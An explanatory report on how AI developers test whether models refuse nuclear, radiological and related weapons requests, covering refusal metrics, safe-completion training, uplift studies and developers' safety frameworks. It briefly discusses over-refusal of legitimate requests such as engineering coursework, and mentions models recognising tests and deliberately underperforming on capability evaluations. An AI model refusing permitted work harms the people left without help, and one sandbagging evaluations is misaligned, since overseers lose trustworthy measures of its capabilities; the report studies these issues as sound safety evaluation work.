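# How AI developers test whether models refuse nuclear, radiological and related weapons requests, and where the tests fall short

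## What are nuclear, radiological and CBRN-adjacent requests, and what does a refusal test measure?

Governments usually group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together as weapons of mass destruction. Companies that build large AI models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, train the models to decline requests that could help someone make or use such a weapon, then run refusal tests to measure how reliably they decline. Nuclear and radiological requests are hard to classify for these tests because the physics behind the weapons is also the physics of power stations and cancer treatment, and because some of the requests that worry experts most never mention a weapon.

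A nuclear weapon releases energy by fission or fusion. A radiological weapon causes harm by spreading radioactive material or exposing people to it. The best-known type is the dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material with a conventional explosive. The Congressional Research Service counts dirty bombs among CBRN weapons in *Dirty Bombs* (2011), but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says a nuclear bomb's explosion is millions of times more powerful than a dirty bomb's. In its *Backgrounder on Dirty Bombs*, the NRC says the explosive in most dirty bombs would hurt people more than the radiation would. It prefers the phrase "weapon of mass disruption" because the main effects are contamination and fear. A single CBRN score can therefore cover requests whose worst outcomes differ greatly in scale.

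### Legitimate, harmful and ambiguous requests

People have many ordinary reasons to ask about radioactive material. Hospitals use it to diagnose and treat illness, and industrial firms use it to sterilise equipment and inspect welds. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the states that share its regulatory work administer more than 22,000 licences for such material, and the vast majority of the material would be useless in a dirty bomb.

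Plainly legitimate requests come from this everyday activity. A student works through a reactor physics problem set, an engineer checks a cooling calculation, a nurse asks how to protect staff during a scan that uses a radioactive tracer, or an analyst compares two arms control treaties. A request is plainly harmful when the user asks for help building a weapon or says they want to contaminate a place where people live. Other requests are ambiguous. A novelist may want a believable theft from a nuclear site, or someone may ask, without giving a reason, how such a site protects its material.

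OpenAI researchers Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) use much the same division in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They sort prompts into benign, malicious and "dual-use", meaning prompts that look legitimate but could lead to harm, depending on how much operational detail the answer contains. They label each prompt from its text alone, without knowing who wrote it. They acknowledge that intent is partly a matter of judgement, and that their automated labeller tends to label some arguably dual-use prompts as malicious. Two developers could therefore draw the lines in different places and get different scores for identical model behaviour.

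The ambiguity also arises in real conversations. Anthropic built a nuclear classifier, a separate AI system that labels conversations as concerning or benign, and tried it on some conversations with its Claude models. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events.

### Why facility security and illicit materials count

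A CBRN-adjacent request could contribute to the same kind of harm as a weapons request without asking for a weapon. The main nuclear examples are requests about the security of facilities and about illegally acquiring radioactive or nuclear material. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, runs an *AI-Nuclear Workstream* that covers nuclear and radiological threats, including the targeting of facilities.

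The reasons for drawing the boundary this widely come largely from workshops that the Frontier Model Forum held in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. According to the Forum's *Research Update* (2026), the nuclear security experts who took part repeatedly identified two outcomes as the most severe: the theft of nuclear material that someone could use in a device, and the sabotage of a facility that seriously harms people and the environment. Neither requires the perpetrator to ask an AI model about weapon design. The experts also regarded access to high-quality nuclear material, more than knowledge, as the main obstacle for a malicious actor. If they are right, a request about obtaining material bears on that obstacle more directly than many questions about weapon physics do.

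Weapon design is also hard for a private company to study without classified information. The Frontier Model Forum sees facility and material security, which it describes as "upstream from weapons development", as a way around that difficulty. This only partly solves the problem, because much of the information about how particular sites protect themselves is also sensitive or classified.

Including these requests makes the sorting harder. The Frontier Model Forum argues that specialist knowledge that is dangerous in itself is easier to identify in chemistry and biology. A question about access control or computer networks at a nuclear plant may look just like a question about any other critical infrastructure, and the person asking may well be responsible for protecting it. The Forum also suggests that strengthening the facilities' defences may deserve more attention than the capabilities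 of AI models. This view is part of a wider dispute over how much help a model could give.

### Capability, refusal and safeguard tests

Developers report their tests in system cards, which some of them call model cards. A system card accompanies a model's release and describes the model's capabilities, its protections and the decision to deploy it. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which cover all its models together and appear on a separate schedule. A system card can change after publication. OpenAI published the card for its GPT-6 Astra model on September 3, 2026 and revised it on three dates that month, once to correct scores from a health benchmark that it had configured wrongly.

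Readers of these documents need to keep three tests apart, since all of them can appear under the general heading of safety.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, whether or not it would refuse to help. It often measures uplift, meaning how much the model improves a person's ability to cause harm compared with public tools alone. Refusals distort the results because a model that declines to answer gets the same score as one that cannot answer. Developers therefore use a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that refusals tended to lower the results of several chemical and biological weapons evaluations, so Anthropic took a number of the scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot of the model. That snapshot still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction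 of tasks. Anthropic judged the effect too small to change its conclusions, but it is a reason to treat such scores as lower bounds.

A refusal test measures whether the model declines or safely redirects requests it should not fulfil. Developers run it on the model they intend to release, since the helpful-only version would be useless here. Anthropic uses clearly harmful prompts, clearly benign prompts and prompts with an ambiguous context. For the harmful prompts, it reports the harmless response rate, the share of prompts to which the model's answer did not facilitate the harm. For the benign prompts, it reports the share that the model declined to engage with. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a similar measure, the safe completion rate, which is how often the model's responses and actions comply with OpenAI's safety policies.

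Anthropic and OpenAI both run these tests without the extra protections that their products add around the model. OpenAI says it does this to make sure the model's underlying behaviour is good enough by itself. Test reports still need to specify what instructions the model was given. Anthropic tests once through its developer interface with no standing instructions, and once with the instructions it gives the model on its consumer site. Across all policy areas, Fable 5.1's harmless response rate was 94.67% without the instructions and 99.53% with them. In connection with its alignment tests, OpenAI names another complication, evaluation awareness, which means that a model may recognise it is being tested and behave differently as a result.

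A safeguard test measures whether the whole deployed system stops the harm. A safeguard is any protection a developer puts in place against misuse, and the model's refusal training is only one layer. Classifiers may block an answer the model would have given, and the developer may restrict access. (The older, unrelated term "IAEA safeguards" refers to the inspections and other checks that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to verify that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.) In one safeguard test, on cybersecurity, the outside firm 10a Labs put more than 6,700 automated and manual prompts to Fable 5.1 and, as Anthropic reports, obtained nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon.

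Anthropic's products show the difference between testing a model and testing a system. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for their successors. Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, is open to all users, while organisations must apply for Mythos. A refusal test of the shared model therefore produces one result for two products that block different things.

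A poor refusal score does not prove that a product gives dangerous help, because a classifier may block the answer or the model may know nothing useful. A good score does not show how much the model knows or what would happen if someone got past its refusals.

### Counting the errors

A refusal test has four possible outcomes once the ambiguous cases are set aside. Suppose a developer gives a model 100 harmful and 200 benign nuclear prompts. The numbers in this table are invented.

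| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | Correct refusal: 92 | Under-refusal: 8 |
| **Benign request** | Over-refusal: 6 | Correct answer: 194 |

Under-refusal is helping with a request that the model should have declined. Its rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answered, here 8 out of 100, or 8%. Over-refusal is declining a legitimate request, and its rate here is 6 out of 200, or 3%. Each rate uses only its own row of the table, so adding more benign prompts would not lower the under-refusal rate.

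Classifier tests label the columns "flagged" and "not flagged", and use two further terms. The detection rate is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign items that it flags by mistake. If a refusal counts as a flag, the detection rate is 100% minus the under-refusal rate, and the false positive rate equals the over-refusal rate. The model in the example therefore has a detection rate of 92% and a false positive rate of 3%.

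Developers sometimes report overall accuracy instead, which is the share of all prompts the model handles correctly. In the example, that is 286 out of 300, or about 95.3%. Accuracy depends on the mix of prompts. With 1,000 benign prompts instead of 200 and the same two error rates, it would rise to about 96.5%, although the model would be just as likely to help with a harmful request.

Both rows of the table are needed. A model that refused everything would have a perfect detection rate and a false positive rate of 100%, and OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a short public account of the work by Yuan and colleagues, concedes that such a model would count as safe. For nuclear requests, Anthropic describes the two errors as refusing legitimate engineering coursework and inadvertently assisting bad actors. The second could do far more harm, but the table gives every error the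 same weight, so someone has to decide how many wrongly refused students to accept in order to prevent one dangerous answer.

### Hard refusals and safe completions

The table also classes every response as either a refusal or an answer. This works for a hard refusal, in which the model declines and offers nothing else, but not for a safe completion, in which the model helps as far as is safe and leaves out the harmful part.

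OpenAI moved from training for refusals to training for safe completions with GPT-5 in August 2025. Under the older method, the model learned to judge the request and then either comply fully or decline. Yuan and colleagues found this brittle. In their example, OpenAI's earlier o3 model received two requests for the same technical information about fireworks. It refused the one that sounded slightly more sinister and answered the other in full, although the answer would have been equally useful to someone with bad intentions in either case.

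The newer method judges the answer instead. During training, one automated grader gives each answer a safety score *s* between 0 and 1, and another gives it a helpfulness score *h* on the same scale. The reward is the product of the two:

*r* = *h* × *s*

A response that severely violates the safety policy has *s* = 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal may have *s* = 1, but it gets little reward because its helpfulness score, *h*, is low. When a complete answer would be unsafe, the model gets the most reward by offering something useful that is safe to provide. The helpfulness grader gives credit for sound alternatives and a clear explanation of why the model declined.

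In the first stage of this training, Yuan and colleagues teach the model to choose among a direct answer, a safe completion, and a refusal that points the user towards something constructive. The policy on wrongdoing forbids "meaningful facilitation", meaning responses that would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. The model should also decline if the user states a clear intention to do harm, even when the information requested is general enough to be allowed otherwise.

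For an adjacent request such as the unexplained question about how a nuclear site protects its material, a safe completion could explain that facilities use several independent layers of protection and guard their most sensitive material most heavily, which is general guidance that the IAEA publishes. It would leave out the arrangements at any particular site. If the prompt stood in the harmful row, someone who counted only refusals would record this answer as a failure. Under Anthropic's harmless response rate, it would count as a success, provided the grader agreed that the general explanation did not facilitate the harm.

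## How much could an AI model help someone cause nuclear or radiological harm?

A refusal can prevent no more harm than the answer would have caused. If a model would only repeat what a search engine finds in a minute, refusing barely hinders a malicious user and still inconveniences a student who asks the same question. Refusing matters far more if the answer would have made a hopeless plan workable. The importance of a refusal test therefore depends on uplift, meaning how much the model adds to what a user could do without it. For nuclear and radiological harm, the public evidence on uplift includes expert workshops, developers' own capability evaluations and a large controlled study at Amazon, and their findings do not all agree.

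### The barrier of physical access

The main reason to expect little uplift is that an attacker's hardest problem may be physical. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) makes this argument. The Frontier Model Forum published this research update after holding workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP). At the workshops, AI specialists and nuclear security experts discussed only whether the most advanced AI could give a human attacker distinctive help towards a high-consequence nuclear outcome. They did not cover risks from AI systems that nuclear facilities use in their own operations.

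The two outcomes that most worried the experts, theft of material and sabotage of a facility, both depend on access. A thief has to reach the stores of high-quality material inside a guarded site, and a saboteur has to reach systems whose failure could release a great deal of radiation. Even a perfect understanding of weapon physics wouldn't help someone get past a site's defences, which is why the Frontier Model Forum calls access to material the "principal bottleneck". It also says that physical barriers and mature security arrangements reduce AI-related nuclear risk in a way that has no equivalent in biosecurity or cybersecurity.

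The experts still named three broad areas in which AI could in theory weaken these protections:

- synthesising information to discover vulnerabilities
- planning and carrying out attacks
- manipulating people and systems

None of these is specific to nuclear facilities. The Frontier Model Forum calls the list preliminary and expects AI to speed up existing threats more than to create new ones.

All three areas depend on someone finding and combining information about facilities and the people who work there. The civilian nuclear sector has long been open with the public about safety and operations, which may have carried less risk when a person had to request each document and piece the contents together by hand. VCDNP's *AI and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025) raises the same concern about AI models in general, describing them as a valuable tool for a wide range of criminals because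 they can gather and process information quickly and with little supervision.

The experts therefore take AI risk more seriously than the phrase "principal bottleneck" suggests. Material is the main barrier, but it is protected partly by outsiders' ignorance of how any particular site guards it. The workshops gathered expert judgement and did not measure a model, so they cannot show how much difference a model makes in practice.

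### Google's tests of Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* in November 2025, when it released the model. The section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks measures the model's capability, not its refusals. It mainly assesses whether the model had reached a "Critical Capability Level", a threshold at which a model without protections could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. For CBRN, a model reaches the threshold if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add to expected harm on a severe scale.

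Google DeepMind used four main methods. It gave the model multiple-choice questions, which test the kind of knowledge an attacker would need but can't show whether that knowledge would be enough. It asked open-ended questions and examined the answers for signs of useful help. It had experts red-team the model by playing an attacker and trying to extract helpful information. Outside groups also ran tests using methods they chose themselves. Google also considered early results from a randomised laboratory trial, but the trial was about biology and used an older Gemini model.

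The methods did not cover the four weapon classes equally. Google published multiple-choice results only for biology and chemistry, so the published nuclear and radiological findings come from the open-ended questions, the red-teaming and the outside tests. In the red-teaming, the experts compared the model's help with a short summary of what a person could find using the internet alone, so an alarming answer could count for little if the same content was already online.

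By that standard, Google DeepMind found minimal uplift in both domains. In the radiological domain, the model mainly saved time by gathering public information, and its answers lacked enough detail to act on. In the nuclear domain, its answers were generally accurate and actionable but added little to what was already on the web. The nuclear finding therefore depends heavily on comparing the answers with the web. If Google DeepMind had graded the answers on their own, the nuclear ones would have looked more worrying than the radiological ones.

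The outside testers rated the model's potential for malign misuse in the radiological and nuclear domains as "moderate", the second of four steps on their scale (minimal, moderate, significant and catastrophic). They judged that the answers were not actionable and complete enough to provide significant uplift. Google DeepMind calls this consistent with its own results, although it described the uplift as "minimal", which is one step lower on the testers' scale. The two ratings may not be comparable, since misuse potential and uplift over the web are different quantities. Google does not name the testers or explain how the steps differ, which makes it hard to tell how close the model came to "significant".

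Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither the CBRN threshold nor the lower "alert threshold", which is meant to give early warning. An older model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the alert threshold. Google revised its framework between the two assessments to give more weight to likely real-world harm and less to capability in isolation, so the different results do not show that capability fell. Google also acknowledges that its estimates of harm are highly uncertain because there is so little historical data, and it kept its CBRN protections in place as a precaution.

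The thresholds changed again before Gemini 4. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, added "Tracked Capability Levels" in areas including CBRN, for significant risks that could appear before a model reaches the threshold for severe ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, assesses CBRN capability against both levels. Its CBRN assessment runs to about twelve pages, compared with three for Gemini 3 Pro, and adds a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. The new section is useful because a model that holds back in a capability test would look safer than it is.

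The Gemini 4 report also has a separate chapter on safeguards against misuse. One section examines how well the safeguards cover CBRN as a whole. Other sections examine how well they withstand attempts to bypass them for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological harm, but none does so for nuclear and radiological harm. Because there is an extra threshold and the tests are different, a verdict on Gemini 4 would not be directly comparable with the 2025 verdict on Gemini 3 Pro.

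### Amazon's controlled study

Expert red-teaming shows what a model can produce. It is a weaker guide to what a person with little training could do with the model, because experts know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, studied non-experts directly in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They tested a frontier model that Amazon had not yet released, and they covered all four CBRN domains, while much of the earlier controlled research had looked only at biology.

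The researchers invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 participants whose plans they could use. Most had taken some relevant coursework, but none had a completed degree in the field. Each wrote a plan for a hypothetical attack, which nobody carried out. The participants fell into three groups:

- The crossover group planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second.
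- The control group planned once, without the model.
- The treatment group planned once, with the model.

People working without the model could use the public internet and an ordinary search engine. The researchers tried to give each group a similar mix of people with and without experience using language models.

This design separates two kinds of help. "Generative uplift" is help with writing a plan from scratch. The researchers measured it by comparing the treatment group's plans with the first-day plans of the other two groups. "Revisionist uplift" is help with improving an existing plan. They measured it by comparing each crossover participant's second-day plan with the same person's first-day plan. In the radiological domain, the first comparison was between 35 plans and 85, and the second used 43 pairs.

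Experts then graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model. This guards against a grader marking a plan up because an AI system helped write it. At least two technical experts and two specialists in how terrorist and criminal groups operate scored each plan, and others joined when the scores were too far apart. In all, 67 experts took part.

Gupta and colleagues defined "material uplift" in advance by two criteria. The improvement had to be statistically significant at the 5% level, after a correction that makes the test stricter as the number of comparisons grows. It also had to be at least 10% of the measure's range, such as ten percentage points on an estimate from 0 to 100%. At least one measure had to meet both criteria in both comparisons, so a model that helped people start a plan but not improve one would not count.

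Only the radiological domain met this standard.

| Domain | Participants | Confirmed material uplift | Model instruction rated expert-level or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 137 | No | 69% |
| Biological | 139 | No | 19% |
| Radiological | 120 | Yes | 68% |
| Nuclear | 135 | No | 26% |

(The participants in the table add up to 531, slightly more than the total of 527 that the paper gives.)

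The rule implies that access to the model raised the average score for radiological plans by at least a tenth of the scale on at least one measure, both for new plans and for revised ones. Gupta and colleagues report that the gain was most evident in the technical side of plans that people wrote from scratch.

The last column of the table shows why they graded more than the model's output. Experts rated the model's instruction about as highly in the chemical domain as in the radiological one, yet only the radiological plans improved enough to pass. Good instruction gives no uplift if people can do equally well with a search engine, or if they cannot use the instruction to make a better plan.

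The experts also estimated how likely the model-assisted plans were to succeed. Their most cautious average estimate for delivering the weapon was 23% for the radiological plans and 8% for the nuclear ones. The researchers compared these figures with benchmarks based on how often known historical attempts had succeeded. The radiological figure was above its benchmark and the nuclear figure was below. Both figures rate plans made with the model's help, so they do not measure how much the model added.

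The contrast between the two domains should be treated with caution. The nuclear exercise covered illicit material, not making a weapon, so its negative result does not show whether a model could help with weapon design. Participants in the radiological domain also needed at least one college-level course touching on radiation, while those in the nuclear domain needed no background. Some prior knowledge might help a person make better use of a model, although the chemical and biological participants had a similar minimum and showed no confirmed uplift.

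In the revisionist comparison, nobody revised a plan on the second day without the model, so part of any improvement could come from having more time. Requiring a gain in both comparisons reduces this problem, because the people who wrote new plans with the model had only one day. In at least one domain, Gupta and colleagues found statistically significant changes in opposite directions in the two comparisons, so using only one comparison could have led to a misleading conclusion.

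A negative result also doesn't rule out that the model helped. Groups in most domains had only about 45 people, so the study could miss a small improvement, and the 10% rule is designed to exclude small improvements. The experts also judged the plans only on paper. Gupta and colleagues call this the study's most fundamental limitation, and no ethical experiment can remove it.

### Why the result does not describe the released model

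Amazon ran the study before release to decide what protections the model needed. After the radiological finding, it added training data aimed at the kinds of help the study had identified, and it updated the content moderation system that works alongside the model. It then retested the model against the same criteria. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

The radiological uplift was therefore measured in a version of the model that the public did not receive, so it is not a measurement of the released product. But the retest does not establish that the released model gives no radiological help, since a model can fall below the thresholds and still give some. The retest also covers only the conditions Amazon tested, and people may find ways of using the released model that the participants did not try.

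The before-and-after result is still relevant to refusals because it suggests that the uplift was real and that training and moderation could reduce it. It does not show how much of the reduction came from the model declining more often and how much came from the moderation system.

Google's results also need qualifying, because Google DeepMind ran its full set of CBRN tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro. It then did limited further testing on the final version and found no reason to repeat the whole assessment.

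### Do refusals matter if material is the barrier?

One reading of this evidence is that nuclear refusals matter little. If an attacker cannot get the material, explaining the physics changes nothing, and Google DeepMind found that the nuclear answers contained little that was not already on the web. It could also be argued that models contain no nuclear secrets to withhold. On this view, a strict refusal policy mostly hinders students and engineers.

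A simple calculation shows how far the argument goes. Suppose an attacker's chance of success is the chance of getting the material multiplied by the chance of managing everything else once they have it:

*P*(success) = *P*(material) × *P*(everything else, given the material)

In this invented example, a model doubles the second factor from 20% to 40%. If the chance of getting the material is 1 in 1,000, the overall chance rises from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 2,500. If that chance is 1 in 5, the overall chance rises from 4% to 8%. The overall chance doubles in both cases, but the absolute increase is 200 times larger in the second.

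A strong material barrier makes a model's help matter less, but it doesn't make that help irrelevant, and a more severe outcome can offset the difference. In this example, the model's help would add the same expected harm in both cases if the outcome behind the stronger barrier were 200 times worse. A nuclear explosion could well be that much worse than a dirty bomb, which is a reason for models to keep refusing weapons requests even if uplift is small and success is very unlikely.

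The calculation also assumes that the model has no effect on the first factor, which would be wrong for adjacent requests about obtaining material or about site security. Amazon's nuclear exercise, which was about illicit material, found no confirmed uplift. That is mildly reassuring, but it is one result from one model, and the participants had little or no training in nuclear science.

The other reading is that refusals matter more for radiological harm and for information about facilities than for bomb design. The argument that material is hard to get is weaker for radiological harm. The experts at the Frontier Model Forum's workshops were talking about weapons-usable nuclear material, which is kept at heavily protected sites. Hospitals and industrial firms hold other radioactive material in many more places, although the NRC considers the vast majority of it useless in a dirty bomb. Amazon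 also confirmed uplift in the radiological domain.

Amazon's finding seems to conflict with Google's report of minimal radiological uplift. The two companies tested different models several months apart, which alone could explain the difference. They also measured different things. Google's experts looked for information beyond what was available on the web and gave the model little credit for saving time, while Amazon's graders assessed people's final plans. A model that adds no new facts could still help a novice by selecting, ordering and explaining public ones, and a test mainly for new information would tend to miss this. The Frontier Model Forum's concern about the synthesis of public information is about the same kind of help.

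The case that a model could help someone sabotage a nuclear facility rests more on reasoning than on measurement. The Frontier Model Forum says conventional nuclear security works partly by limiting what an attacker can learn about a specific site. Restricting that information is therefore part of the barrier to an attack, so the usual contrast between knowledge and material does not hold. Neither Google nor Amazon reports a separate result for facility sabotage, so their published findings don't show how much a model would help.

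A model's refusal also doesn't stop someone from using a different model. When Google DeepMind decides whether a release is acceptable, it considers the added risk likely to be low if other public models are similarly capable and have few protections. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer relied on it, none would have much reason to make its models refuse. The Frontier Model Forum raises the possibility of limiting how much sensitive information about nuclear facilities is public, and therefore available to models. It leaves open whether AI developers or the nuclear industry are better placed to do this.

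Developers' stated policies do not always reflect these differences. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), for example, describes safeguards for refusing requests that "lower the barriers" to developing CBRN weapons, and groups all four classes together even though their barriers differ. On present evidence, a developer that tested only questions about bomb physics would focus on the area where access to material limits an attacker most, and would miss the radiological requests for which Amazon measured a clear effect.

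## Which developers and governments test for nuclear and radiological misuse?

Amazon found its radiological effect because, unusually, it ran the same study in all four CBRN domains. Large American developers tend to name all four in at least one policy document but test mainly biology.

The table compares five of them, starting with their safety frameworks. A safety framework lists the severe risks a developer watches for and usually sets capability thresholds at which the developer must add protections.

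| Developer | Does a framework name nuclear and radiological risk? | Is capability tested there? | Are refusals tested there? | Is there a separate published result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes in its compliance framework, but its voluntary policy has no threshold for either | Not among the weapons tests for Fable 5.1 | Nuclear classifier tested; the general refusal test spans many policy areas | Yes, for the classifier |
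| OpenAI | Yes, but without thresholds | Yes for o1; not a rated category for GPT-6 Astra | Yes, according to OpenAI | Yes, for o1's capability |
| Google | Yes, with thresholds that cover all four domains | Yes, for Gemini 3 Pro | For CBRN as a whole, with Gemini 4 | Yes, for Gemini 3 Pro's capability |
| xAI | CBRN as a group | No, only biology and chemistry for Grok 4.20 | General refusal test with no breakdown by weapon | Not for Grok 4.20 |
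| Amazon | Yes, with one threshold for all four domains | Not for Nova Premier in 2025; yes in the 2026 study | Refusals recorded for biology prompts in 2025 | Yes, for uplift in 2026 |

The Anthropic and OpenAI entries rely partly on system cards from September 2026, and both companies have released newer models since. The table leaves out Meta, Microsoft and all Chinese developers, so it can't show how common these gaps are across the industry.

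### How OpenAI narrowed its framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which severe risks the company measures before a release. In the first version, OpenAI tracked all four CBRN domains as a single category and tested nuclear and radiological capability directly. For o1, it recruited nine specialists with government and industry experience to question a helpful-only version of the model.

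OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) separated nuclear and radiological capability from biological and chemical capability. Biological and chemical capability stayed a "Tracked Category", which OpenAI measures for every major release against two thresholds, High and Critical. Nuclear and radiological capability became a "Research Category", which OpenAI thinks needs more work before it can meet the criteria for tracking.

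If a model reaches the High threshold in biology, OpenAI can't release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. Nuclear and radiological capability has no threshold, so no test result in that area would automatically delay a release. OpenAI instead plans to strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government. Its commitment to publish capability evaluations for major releases also applies only to the tracked categories, which exclude nuclear and radiological capability.

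OpenAI gives two main reasons for the change. Basic information about nuclear weapon design is public, but making a working weapon takes extensive, classified expertise, so a company can't fully study the subject outside a classified setting. There are also large physical barriers, such as the need for specialised equipment and fissile material, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction.

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria, based partly on Meta's framework. The risk must be plausible, measurable and severe. It must also be "net new", meaning that existing tools without advanced AI could not produce the same outcome, and its harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI does not say which criteria its reasons relate to. Secrecy seems to relate mostly to whether the risk is measurable, and the physical barriers to whether it is plausible.

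Both reasons concern nuclear weapons, so they don't explain why radiological risk was moved too. A dirty bomb requires neither a classified design nor fissile material. The scale of harm might be a better explanation. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and many dirty bombs would probably fall short of that. OpenAI makes a similar argument when it says that nuclear risks are likely to be substantially more severe than radiological ones, and that it will therefore prioritize nuclear research. Amazon later found radiological uplift, which is a reason to question that priority.

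In his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supported the change. He called biology by far the biggest of the four threats and was satisfied that nuclear and radiological risk still got enough attention. But he strongly objected to OpenAI's decision, made at the same time, to move some risks from autonomous AI out of the tracked categories.

OpenAI continued testing refusals after it moved the category. It says it builds safeguards against high-risk questions about making weapons and evaluates how well its models refuse them. Its refusal tests can therefore include nuclear requests, even though its routine capability tests do not cover nuclear capability.

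### Anthropic's two policies

Anthropic's voluntary policy has narrowed in a similar way. An earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how the company manages catastrophic risks, set thresholds for CBRN weapons as a group. In March 2025, the company added a CBRN threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). A state might get nuclear material more easily than a small group could, so a model's technical help could matter more to a state.

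Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the earlier versions in February 2026. Its two weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The higher threshold covers help with new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic revised the higher threshold in May 2026 but kept it limited to chemical and biological weapons.

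Another threshold covers AI systems that could automate the work of large research teams, and weapons development is one of its fields of concern. For now, Anthropic tests models against that threshold only on AI research.

Anthropic says it rewrote the policy mainly because one company cannot keep the overall risk low if its competitors don't take similar precautions. That reason applies equally to biological and nuclear weapons, so it doesn't explain the difference in treatment.

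The capability tests cover the same weapons as the thresholds. For Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had specialists in biology and chemistry try to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help, and it ran automated tests in virology and biological design. The system card's weapons section describes no equivalent tests of nuclear or radiological capability.

Anthropic says its Frontier Compliance Framework does cover nuclear threats, along with chemical, biological and radiological ones. It wrote this framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, to comply with SB 53, a California law. Since January 2026, the law has required developers of frontier models to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as its view of best practice, which may differ from what the law requires.

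### What a broad framework does and doesn't require

OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is meant to satisfy both the California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and which names all four CBRN domains. It sets a much lower threshold for harm than the older Preparedness Framework. Its definition of systemic risk includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A radiological attack could meet that threshold while causing far fewer than the thousands of casualties specified in the Preparedness Framework.

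The wider scope has little effect on how OpenAI grades its models. OpenAI sorts CBRN capability into three tiers. Tier 1, for minimal or minor help, could apply to any type of weapon, but the definitions of tiers 2 and 3 focus on biological and chemical threats. A model that gave a novice substantial help with a radiological device would not clearly fit any tier. OpenAI repeats its point about classified information and says it will keep developing threat models for nuclear and radiological risk. When it announced the document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

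Google DeepMind's framework groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, both in its threshold for severe harm and in its newer, lower Tracked Capability Level. The lower level is for attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm", so it may be more relevant to radiological weapons.

A model could reach a combined CBRN threshold through biology alone, so readers who know only that it reached the threshold can't judge its nuclear risk. Google avoided this problem for Gemini 3 Pro by describing its findings in each domain.

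Under the framework, Google DeepMind considers the risk acceptable if a model is below both levels, on the grounds that the model lacks the necessary capability. If the model has reached either level, Google assesses how much risk remains with protections in place, and the evidence can include refusal rates and tests of whether people can get around the safeguards. Google may also test refusals for other reasons. But if a framework requires refusal evidence only after tests find a capability, it may never require that evidence in a domain where the capability tests are weak.

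Amazon has changed its testing considerably without changing the scope of its Frontier Model Safety Framework. The framework has a single threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, which a model crosses if its expert-level instruction would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy such a weapon. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025), the first full evaluation under this framework, reported automated results only for biology and chemistry. An outside firm, Nemesys Insights, then tested the model with 120 prompts chosen by experts, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and delivery systems, with none in a nuclear or radiological category.

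Nemesys limited its conclusion to biological threats, but Krishna and colleagues reported that the model was within the safety threshold for CBRN as a whole, including two domains for which they gave no results. Amazon and Nemesys filled much of this gap a year later with the study by Gupta and colleagues.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has a similar mismatch. The section headed "CBRN" defines the risk as help with any of the four types of weapon, but its results are for five biology tests and one chemistry test. xAI also added input filters, which screen users' requests before the model answers, for restricted chemical and biological knowledge. The card mentions no such filter for nuclear or radiological knowledge.

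xAI's refusal results can't fill the gap. They come from several thousand harmful prompts in six languages, and xAI reports them as a single rate. A reader can't tell how many of the prompts, if any, were about nuclear or radiological weapons.

### Why biology comes first

Developers most often justify their focus on biology by the scale of possible harm. xAI says biological weapons probably have the greatest potential for harm and that advanced models may make them significantly easier to develop. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests over chemical ones because biological threats could be more severe, and uses the biological results as indicators for the whole category.

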